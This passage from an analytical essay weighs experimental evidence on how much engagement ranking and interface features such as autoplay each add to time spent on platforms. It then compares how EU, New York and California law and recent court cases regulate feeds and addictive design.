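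The twelve-second example supports a weaker claim than "by design" implies. It shows that a recommender can't be sure which desire it is serving, but in the first of the six situations it serves the right one. How often it goes wrong depends on how common each situation is. The mixed results from surveys of Twitter and X users suggest that behaviour gives some information about what people endorse but is an unreliable guide to it.

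"By design" also means something different here from what it means in the literature on dark patterns. Brown attributes users' frustration to the kind of data that platforms rely on, not to any intention to frustrate them, and a platform with good intentions could cause it too. The argument is therefore a poor basis for calling a feed a dark pattern under definitions that require intent, though it fits the test of undermining autonomy.

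Brown does not think recommenders are bad for people in general. They relieve information overload and can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House, for example, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. But people who don't know why they are seeing something may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one of Brown's hypothetical cases, a progressive Muslim woman decides from her feed that she must behave like a conservative one, though the software may have chosen what to show her simply from her address.

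Brown proposes asking people what they want to see, basing recommendations on their answers, and explaining each recommendation to them. This would still be a recommender system, so Brown's argument is an objection to relying on behavioural data, not to recommending in general. The proposal also depends on people answering, and few use the controls they already have.

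## Studies that remove the ranking or the interface feature

Definitions cannot show how much of people's time on a platform comes from its ranking and how much from features such as autoplay. Experiments can help by switching off one and leaving the other on. There are four possible combinations:

| | Engagement-prolonging features on | Engagement-prolonging features off |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement ranking on** | The ordinary service | Netflix with autoplay disabled |
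| **Engagement ranking off** | Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X | None of the trials below |

"Off" is only approximate, because a chronological feed can still scroll endlessly and Netflix without autoplay still shows a "Next Episode" button. Trials of time limits and payments fit none of the cells, because they change the user's options or incentives and leave the service as it is.

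### Feeds without engagement ranking

During the 2020 US election, a team led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The team recruited around 40,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

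After three months, the chronological feed had substantially reduced activity and time spent. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, participants who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut time spent by about 21%, from 173% to 137% of the average.

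On Facebook, the chronological feed showed users 43% fewer uncivil posts but 69% more posts from untrustworthy sources. It had no significant effect on political attitudes, including polarisation.

A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election*, argues that a chronological feed is a poor substitute because the pool of posts suits a ranked one. Without ranking, a user may see every post from every group she has joined, and people who post constantly take up much of the feed. Some of the drop in time spent may therefore be due to worse filtering as well as the removal of an engagement target. Milli and colleagues also point out that the trial could not show how people would post if everyone's feed were chronological.

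Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the ranking on and switching it off. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of participants already used the chronological one. Without X's involvement, the researchers paid people to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Their main sample was 4,965 active American users.

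Moving X users from the chronological feed to the ranked feed raised a combined measure of self-reported engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Moving users the other way lowered it by 0.06, a change that could be due to chance. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 82% of those moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

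Switching the ranking on shifted people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected polarisation or party loyalty. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

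If the ranking influenced which accounts a long-standing user follows, switching it off does not undo all of its effects, because she still follows those accounts. Trials that only remove a ranking could therefore understate its effect. The evidence for this is weaker for engagement than for political views, because the margins of error for the two engagement effects overlap. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who had not.

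### Feeds with a different ranking

A platform can also replace its ranking with another one. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election campaign. Some favoured constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both political parties, and one added news from credible sources. The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared.

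Over six months, the new rankings together reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by about 19 seconds on X. The increase on X suggests that its own ranking was not maximising the time these users spent there. The new rankings also slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

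The small changes fit the idea that people value having a filter and that the filter need not aim at engagement. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, so feeds on people's phones stayed the same. The effects might have been larger if the new rankings had applied everywhere.

### Netflix without autoplay

Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the US. They randomly chose 38 to turn autoplay off, while the others kept it on. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared each group's viewing during the study with its viewing in the previous six months.

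Disabling autoplay had these estimated effects, after allowing for changes in the control group:

- Daily viewing fell by 21 minutes.
- The average session became 17.6 minutes shorter.
- The gap between programmes within a session grew by 24 seconds.
- The time between sessions did not change detectably.

This pattern is consistent with autoplay removing a moment when people might stop watching. One participant said that having to reach for the remote made them notice they were on their third episode.

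Both groups watched more during the trial than before it, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The 21-minute difference is therefore not a 42% fall from the roughly 50 minutes a day that participants had watched before the trial. If both groups started near 50 minutes, the control group must have reached more than 71, so the difference was less than 30% of the control group's viewing.

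The trial was also very small, with two groups of 38 people. Schaffner and colleagues judged whether the results were due to chance from how much each group's viewing had varied in the past. That method does not fully allow for the possibility that two groups this small would react differently to being studied. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Netflix's records show only what played, so some of the extra viewing may have been episodes that played while nobody watched. Several participants used Netflix to relax or fall asleep. If someone falls asleep during one episode and autoplay starts two more, Netflix still records those two as engagement.

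Participants were divided about autoplay. Before the trial, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% disagreed with the statement that they liked programmes to play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. The researchers excluded anyone who had disabled autoplay before the study, so the sample probably left out some of the people who disliked it most.

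### Notifications and interruptions

*Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a Netflix test of push notifications, such as reminders that a programme is available. About 2,000 members had some chance of receiving a notification each day for about a week. Notifications increased engagement by an estimated 0.17, but the paper's account of the test does not say what one unit represents, so the estimate does not show how many minutes they added.

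Other studies try to interrupt scrolling without removing it. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) reports that showing people a live view of their own face could interrupt their scrolling through YouTube Shorts. In the lab experiment, 84 participants, 21 in each condition, could watch for up to 30 minutes. *Can't Stop* (2026) compares visual and touch-based interruptions on short-video apps and considers how their effects depend on a person's traits and situation.

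Such trials test possible remedies, but they do not measure how much infinite scroll increases use. An interruption that shows readers their own faces, for example, may do more than restore the stopping point that a page break with a "next" button provided on older websites.

### How much use reflects self-control problems

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. People have a self-control problem, in this sense, when they use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. The experiment covered about 2,000 American adults and their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones.

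The estimate combines two results. The first is that optional time limits cut use by 22 minutes a day. For the second, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Those participants used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a fall of 39%. They still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

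The lasting reduction suggests that using an app today makes people want it more later. Allcott and colleagues built this habit into an economic model. In the model, if someone cuts her use by 22 minutes, her habit weakens and her use falls further. Permanently removing self-control problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. A later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, rounds this to about one-third.

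The 22 minutes is a measured result, but the 48 minutes depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds. The main version of the model treats the time limits as a complete cure for self-control problems, which probably makes the estimate too low. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with volunteers. The researchers guided participants through setting limits and expect that simply offering the tool would have had less effect.

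The 31% is the share of use that comes from a lack of self-control, which differs from the share that platforms cause. A person may lack self-control over messages from friends, which need neither ranking nor autoplay. A ranking may also add an hour of use that she fully endorses, and the 31% would not include that hour.

### What YouTube users blame

In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (2021), Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues asked 120 American users of the YouTube app to name three things that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. Of the 467 answers that referred to a particular part of the app, 246 were about feeling less in control.

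| Part of the app | Times mentioned | Share saying it reduced control | Approximate number of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% | 99 |
| Advertisements | 55 | 98% | 54 |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% | 28 |
| Search | 36 | 33% | 12 |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% | 8 |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% | 0 |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% | 0 |

Recommendations received about 40% of the complaints and autoplay about 11%. This gap may overstate how much more users blame ranking than the interface, because many of the complaints about recommendations had little to do with being unable to stop. Irrelevant recommendations accounted for 42 complaints, and the lack of good settings for controlling what appeared accounted for about 33 more.

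Only about 24 complaints concerned relevant or engaging recommendations. Some of the users who complained described going down a "rabbit hole", while nearly as many others said relevant recommendations helped them feel in control. If only these complaints are counted, recommendations drew about as many as autoplay.

The survey has other limits. Recommendations appear on almost every screen, so people may recall them more easily. Some users also complained about the "up next" video, which is both a recommendation and the video that autoplay starts. Feeling less in control also doesn't necessarily mean spending more time, as the complaints about advertisements show.

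### Comparing the effects

Several of the trials measured time, so their results can be placed side by side.

| Change | Service | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed for three months | Facebook and Instagram | About −21% |
| Alternative rankings for six months | Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop | −0.37, −0.2 and +0.32 minutes a day |
| Autoplay disabled for 10–17 days | Netflix | −21 minutes a day (less than 30% of the control group's likely viewing) |
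| Optional time limits for 12 weeks | Six types of phone app | −22 minutes a day (16%) |
| Payment to cut use for three weeks | Six types of phone app | −56 minutes a day (39%) |

The X study does not appear because it measured engagement through survey answers and reported it in standard deviations. Converting its 0.14 standard deviations into minutes would require knowing how the answers relate to time.

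The table does not show that autoplay matters more than ranking. Netflix viewers in the trial spent 86% of their time on series, which usually have an obvious next episode, whereas Facebook users scroll through short posts. The Facebook trial replaced a whole ranking system, while the Netflix trial removed only one feature. A 21% loss in a large, three-month trial is much stronger evidence than a loss of up to 30% among 76 people over two weeks.

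Even studies of a single company can be hard to compare. The Netflix simulation described earlier estimated how recommendations affect the chance that a subscriber plays anything on a given day, not how long people watch. In the autoplay trial, turning autoplay off shortened sessions but had no detectable effect on the time between them. Ranking may have more influence on whether people open Netflix and find something to watch, and autoplay on how long they continue, but neither study measured the effects of both features.

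The results suggest that neither ranking nor autoplay alone explains the time people spend on these platforms. Participants spent about four-fifths as much time on Facebook without its ranking, and probably more than two-thirds as much on Netflix without autoplay. The platforms may still have influenced that remaining time, because Facebook's interface features and Netflix's recommender were still running.

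### Why the parts do not add up

The effect of autoplay may depend on the ranking, because a viewer will probably stop a dull video but may let a well-chosen one run. The invented figures below show how many minutes a day a viewer might spend on a video site under each combination of autoplay and ranking.

| Illustrative minutes a day | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Newest videos first | 20 | 24 |
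| Ranked by predicted engagement | 30 | 45 |

Together, autoplay and the ranking add 25 minutes, raising use from 20 to 45. In a trial that disables only autoplay on the full service, use falls by 15 minutes, and in one that removes only the ranking, it falls by 21. These falls add up to 36 minutes, 11 more than the two features add together. The sum is too high because 11 minutes of use occur only when both features are present, so they are lost in each trial and counted twice.

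Adding each feature separately to the bare service creates the opposite problem. Autoplay raises use by 4 minutes and the ranking by 10, which leaves 11 of the 25 minutes unexplained. Averaging the two approaches would assign 9.5 minutes to autoplay and 15.5 to the ranking. This is a convenient way to divide the total, but no fact about the viewer makes it the correct division.

A timer could instead add little if the ranking were so good that viewers would tap on the next video anyway. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feature that makes stopping harder adds more time when the content is already moreish, but the trials above cannot show which pattern is more common.

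The ranking and the interface also affect each other through the data. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that technology companies collect clicks and viewing time in environments full of dark patterns, then treat them as evidence of what people prefer. A ranking trained on records from a service with autoplay may therefore partly reflect autoplay's effects.

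Suppose, again with invented figures, that a site ranks videos by the average minutes watched each time it offers one. When people have to tap to play a video, 30% choose a ten-minute cooking video and watch 8 minutes of it, for an average of 2.4 minutes. Only 5% choose an hour-long recording of rain, and they listen for 30 minutes, for an average of 1.5, so the cooking video ranks higher.

Now the site turns on autoplay, and another 20% of people let the next video play to the end because they have left the room or fallen asleep. This adds 2 minutes to the cooking video's average and 12 to the rain video's. The rain video now ranks higher, with an average of 13.5 minutes against 4.4, although nobody's tastes have changed.

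If researchers turn autoplay off for a few hundred people, the site will still recommend the rain video to them, because the ranking has been trained on everyone else's viewing with autoplay on. The trial therefore doesn't remove autoplay's influence on the ranking. Engineers could reduce this problem by giving less weight to videos that started without a tap.

### An experiment that could settle the shares

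A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more changes, would fill all four cells at once. A video platform could randomly assign people to have the ranking on or off and, separately, autoplay on or off. The interaction is the effect of autoplay with the ranking on minus its effect with the ranking off. In the first invented example, that is 15 − 4 = 11 minutes.

The platform would have to decide what replaces the ranking. A chronological feed makes sense for accounts that a person follows, but a list of the newest films would work poorly on Netflix. A better design would compare a ranking trained on engagement, one trained on users' survey answers, and one without personalisation. Comparing the two trained rankings would show how much the training target matters, and including the unpersonalised one would show how much personalised ranking itself matters. Testing each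 with autoplay on and off would require six groups.

Each group would also need its own ranking model, trained only on that group's behaviour, or data from people with autoplay would affect everyone's rankings. The models should learn from similar amounts of data, so that one does not do better just because its group is larger. The trial should probably last at least six months, since Stray, Baker and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. It should include new users, because the X results suggest that removing a ranking may not reverse its earlier effects.

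The researchers would need to measure time spent, whether people came back, whether they were satisfied, whether they stayed longer than they intended and whether anyone was watching.

Detecting an interaction requires about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Suppose daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. A trial with four groups would need about 930 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-minute interaction at the usual significance level, and about 28,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 2-minute interaction.

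Large platforms could easily run such studies. Zielnicki and colleagues describe a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million people each. But a company that runs a trial alone can choose whether to publish the results. One alternative is the arrangement used in the Facebook and Instagram project, where Meta could reject the academics' designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor their findings.

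Outside researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment. The X and Netflix autoplay studies relied on settings that users could already change, so researchers could pay people to use different combinations of these settings on a service that offers both. The trial of alternative rankings showed that browser extensions can alter feeds without a platform's help, but they do not work in phone apps. Neither method would let researchers retrain the platform's own ranking separately for each group.

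Researchers can control every feature of a site they build themselves. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a research platform for video recommendation experiments. In its case study, the researchers changed how the site chose recommendations on the video page but kept the main feed, the interface and the pool of 1,000 videos the same. Recommendations based on similarity led to longer sessions and more total viewing. Adding an autoplay switch to such a site would allow a full factorial test, though people may behave differently on a research site than on an app they use regularly.

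## How laws divide responsibility between feeds and interfaces

Lawmakers have regulated feeds and interfaces before any experiment has separated their effects. The EU mostly has different rules for the two and is stricter about manipulative interfaces. New York and California have instead passed laws aimed mainly at personalised feeds.

| Law | Interfaces | Feeds | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | No deceptive or manipulative designs (Article 25) | Platforms must explain their ranking (Article 27), and the largest must offer a version without profiling (Article 38) | In force |
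| EU Digital Fairness Act | No manipulative designs (Article 10), and an off switch for features such as autoplay (Article 17) | Unclear whether Article 17 applies | Proposed in November 2026 |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | No overnight notifications about the feed for minors without parental consent | No personalised feed for minors without parental consent | Signed in 2024 |
| California's SB 976 | Limits on notifications to minors and on showing them like counts | No personalised feed for minors without parental consent | Signed in 2024, partly blocked in court |

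### The Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The rules for recommenders are milder. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria their recommenders use and why some count more than others. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning predictions about a person based on personal data.

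A platform may therefore rank posts by predicted watch time if it discloses this and, if it is very large, offers an alternative. It does not have to publish numerical weights like those X released. A chronological feed is enough as the alternative, whatever its quality, and users who would prefer a ranking based on survey answers have no right to one.

The value of this choice also depends on the interface. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled on a case that the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but they made the option hard to find and returned people to the ranked feed when they reopened the app. The court treated this as a dark pattern and ordered Meta to remember users' choices. Meta could still rank posts by predicted engagement for people who had not opted out.

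The largest platforms have a further duty, under Articles 34 and 35, to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to mental and physical well-being. This duty covers both recommenders and interfaces. The Commission relied on it in its February 2026 preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design. It argued that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. Its suggested remedies included gradually disabling infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

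TikTok can respond to these preliminary findings and to the November findings on its "For You" feed before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the Commission is examining similar questions about Snapchat.

The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors under the same law again treat feeds and interfaces separately. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, they advise platforms to give children's explicit choices priority over behavioural data in recommendations. They separately advise platforms to turn off streaks, autoplay, push notifications and read receipts by default.

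### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country applies through its own legislation, with a regulation that applies directly across the EU. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

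The proposal makes clear that consumer law covers people's time as well as their money. Sibony and colleagues point out that Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", like buying something. A design that improperly keeps someone watching could therefore be unfair even if they spend nothing.

Article 10 bans manipulative interfaces in terms close to those of Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it applies to any business with an online interface. Article 25 covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers. Netflix, for example, is not an online platform under the Digital Services Act because it does not publish users' videos, but Article 10 would apply to it.

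An annex also lists ten deceptive designs that would always be illegal, so a regulator would not have to prove that a particular use was unfair. Stanciuc reports that they include false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also mentions fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission could extend the list without passing a new law.

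Article 17 treats addictive features more leniently and would mainly require companies to let adults switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital-rights network EDRi, writes that it covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. These interactions include chatbots that simulate a relationship to keep people talking, according to *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese business report on the draft.

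The proposal would regulate deceptive designs more strictly than others, regardless of how much use they add. For example, it would ban fake notifications but only require an off switch for genuine ones unrelated to the user's own activity, even though these might bring her back to the app just as effectively.

Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the text should make clearer whether an addictive feature can also break Article 10, because a company might otherwise use its off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation. The answer could depend on the same disagreements that divide scholars over whether autoplay is a dark pattern.

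### The KIDS Act

In September 2026, the Commission proposed stricter rules for children in its KIDS Act, which would ban addictive features for them outright, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* that the Commission also plans to keep children under 13 off social media and make companies ensure that their platforms are safe for minors.

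Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that would create legal duties. Together, the proposals would let adults turn off autoplay and would remove it for children.

Rules that apply only to minors would require platforms to know which users are children. Ströbele Romero reports that EDRi objects to such rules partly because they mean more age checks. EDRi would prefer to ban practices that harm people of all ages for all users, and add special protection for children only where they need it.

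### Whether Article 17 covers recommendations

The features that Domínguez de Olazábal, Ströbele Romero and 张 list in describing Article 17 do not include personalised recommendation. In early 2025, however, the Commission was considering letting people opt out of algorithmic recommendations, among other options, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists "unfair personalisation" separately from addictive design. The main rules on personalisation, Articles 12 and 13, cover advertising and prices. They would stop a shop from using a child's profile to charge more in a way likely to cause harm, but they do not address the order of videos in a feed.

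Article 17 could still apply to a ranked feed through its general wording. Stanciuc describes it as covering features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use. If a recommender counts as a feature, one trained to maximise watch time might meet that description. The Commission could also add recommenders explicitly, because Article 17 lets it extend the list of features.

Article 17 therefore seems aimed mainly at interfaces, and it is unclear whether it applies to feeds. EDRi's reaction fits this reading. Ströbele Romero reports that EDRi's Domínguez de Olazábal cited the Commission's criticism of TikTok's recommender and asked why similar practices across the digital economy should escape equally clear rules.

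### New York and California's "addictive feeds"

Laws in New York and California focus on the feed. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, defines an "addictive feed" as one that recommends, selects or prioritises user-generated material based on information about the user or her device. Platforms may not show such a feed to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. California's SB 976, signed three months later, uses nearly the same definition. Both laws exempt some material, such as posts from accounts that the user has asked to see.

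Despite the name, the definition does not require a feed to be addictive or even to aim at engagement. It also does not depend on whether the feed ends or starts videos automatically. The American laws and Article 17 can therefore reach opposite results:

| Feed | New York and California, for a minor without parental consent | Article 17, for an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by predicted watch time, with ten posts to a page and no autoplay | Illegal | Possibly no duty |
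| Newest posts first from accounts the user follows, with endless scrolling and autoplay | Legal | Off switch required |

The American definition also covers feeds designed for the user's benefit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes a recommender for minors that optimises for long-term value. If it used a teenager's past behaviour or survey answers to choose posts from strangers, it would be an "addictive feed" and would need a parent's consent. These laws treat personalisation itself as the problem, although evidence on recommenders suggests its effects depend heavily on the ranking objective.

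New York and California also regulate some parts of the interface. New York's law bars notifications about an addictive feed between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent. California's law covers the same hours and school hours during term. It also requires platforms to hide like counts on minors' posts by default.

### The court challenges

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law as a violation of free speech. In December 2024 a federal district judge let the feed rules stand for the time being but blocked the limits on notifications. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit also declined to block the feed rules but blocked the rule on like counts. By then, the courts had been more willing to block rules on interfaces than rules on feeds.

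The appeals court held that whether a personalised feed is the platform's own speech depends on how the feed works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once. The court did not decide that California may restrict every personalised feed. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

How a feed ranks posts could matter a great deal in those cases. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court compared platforms that choose posts under their own content standards to newspaper editors, whose choices the Constitution protects. But it did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that ranks purely by predicted engagement might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also ranks by quality.

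New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state attorney general issues final rules. In September 2025, the attorney general proposed rules on how platforms should check users' ages and obtain parental consent, and took comments until December.

### The Los Angeles verdict

Section 230, a US federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers suing over harm to young people have concentrated on product design.

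In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had sued over Instagram, YouTube and other services. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. She said designs intended to be addictive had hooked her as a child. According to 张, the court heard that she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager, and her lawyers produced a 2015 Meta document about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them.

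In March the jury found Meta and Google liable and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had allowed the case to go to trial partly because a feature such as infinite scroll could itself cause harm, even if other users had posted the content it displayed.

The damages were for the harm as a whole, so the verdict does not show how much of it came from recommendations and how much from interface features. K.G.M. testified that recommended content, filters and beauty tools had made her more insecure about her appearance. An endless feed of cooking videos might have kept her up just as late without making her more insecure.

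The verdict does not bind juries in other cases. 张 quotes Alexandra Lahav, a law professor at Cornell, who expects a wave of similar litigation. 张 also quotes Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks a series of such verdicts would force companies to rethink their platforms. Four states, including California and Colorado, are seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta, alleging that it deliberately designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to minors and hid the effects.

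Companies' defences can conflict. A company can call its feed its own speech to help with a constitutional challenge, but this can weaken its protection under Section 230, which covers other people's speech. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit used this reasoning against TikTok in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app recommended videos of a "blackout challenge".

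### Objections to regulating addictive design

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that the EU has no clinical basis for its rules. ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category", points out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and says the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It also objects that a definition of addictive features based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

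ITIF is right that the evidence for clinical addiction is weak. The small Netflix trial suggests that autoplay lengthens sessions, but it did not test for addiction. Consumer law does not usually require a medical diagnosis, though. A hidden fee is unfair because it distorts a decision, and Article 17 could be justified on similar grounds if autoplay leads people to watch more than they intended.

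The objection about vagueness is harder to answer. A publisher can reasonably foresee that some readers will stay up too late with a thriller, and the word "excessive" sets no threshold. The list of named features gives companies some certainty, but the general wording leaves regulators to decide what else to include. Requiring an off switch is a modest step, so it needs less evidence than banning the features for children. The case for a ban must show either that the features do more harm to children or that children cannot use the switch sensibly.

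TikTok raised related concerns in the Commission's consultation. It argued that the science on digital addiction is still evolving and that screen time is a poor measure of harm, and it prefers the term "persuasive design" (*TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*). Media trade groups said that autoplay is not inherently harmful and that the law should target services that pose a real risk (MLex, *EU’s digital fairness law could disproportionately hit media, trade groups say*, 2026). Both points are consistent with the finding that the effect of autoplay depends on what it plays. But a broadcaster could comply with Article 17 by adding a switch, and no one would have to decide whether its programmes are harmful.

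Industry groups also say that the new law would repeat existing ones. Peters (2026) argues this for CCIA, a technology trade association, in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission much the same, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, which says the argument has only "surface appeal". The laws do overlap for TikTok, which already faces action over its autoplay, but they overlap much less for streaming services and games outside the Digital Services Act's rules for platforms.

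According to 张, the Commission estimates that the law would bring consumers €13.7 billion a year in benefits, including the value of time they would otherwise lose, against €678 million a year in continuing costs for businesses. These figures cover the whole law, including its rules on subscriptions and prices, so they do not show whether Article 17 alone would be worthwhile. Valuing lost time also requires deciding which hours people would rather not have spent, and researchers have found this hard to measure.

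### Off switches and defaults

Critics who want stronger rules mostly object that Article 17 makes users responsible for protecting themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this option partly because of concerns that it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

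Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave the further reason that many adults like these features, such as streaks that help them exercise or learn a language, according to Ströbele Romero. She accepted that addictive design can harm adults too, and wants people to have a "very visible" option to turn the features off.

This is a good argument against banning streaks for adults, but a weaker one for having them on by default, since people who want a streak could turn it on. The default matters most for the many people who never open the settings. Participants in the Netflix trial were split over whether to restore autoplay, so either default would suit many people badly, and it is harder to tell which would do more harm.

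Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Because this figure covers only supporters of EU action, it does not measure what the public wants. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of the European Parliament, also wants the features off by default.

Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears that the rule will produce another "stupid cookie banner" that makes people accept or refuse a list of features whenever they visit a site. She also noted that the technology companies had asked for an opt-out. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks frustration with badly designed controls could later become an excuse to weaken the law, as she believes happened with cookie consent.

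Article 29 of the proposal would ban interface designs that undermine compliance with the new digital rules, as Sibony and colleagues note, so a company that made its off switch hard to find would break the law. But users might still not use a switch that is easy to find. YouTube's autoplay switch is already in the video player, so Article 17 might change little there.

Neither default would remove the commercial incentive. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs predictably result from business models that depend on engagement. The Commission has left the main one, personalised advertising, in place. An official told journalists that it remains a "lawful business model", although the proposal would restrict it for minors and limit the use of sensitive data. If users switched off a feature, a company could replace it with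 a new one, and regulators would then have to show that the new one also falls under Article 17.
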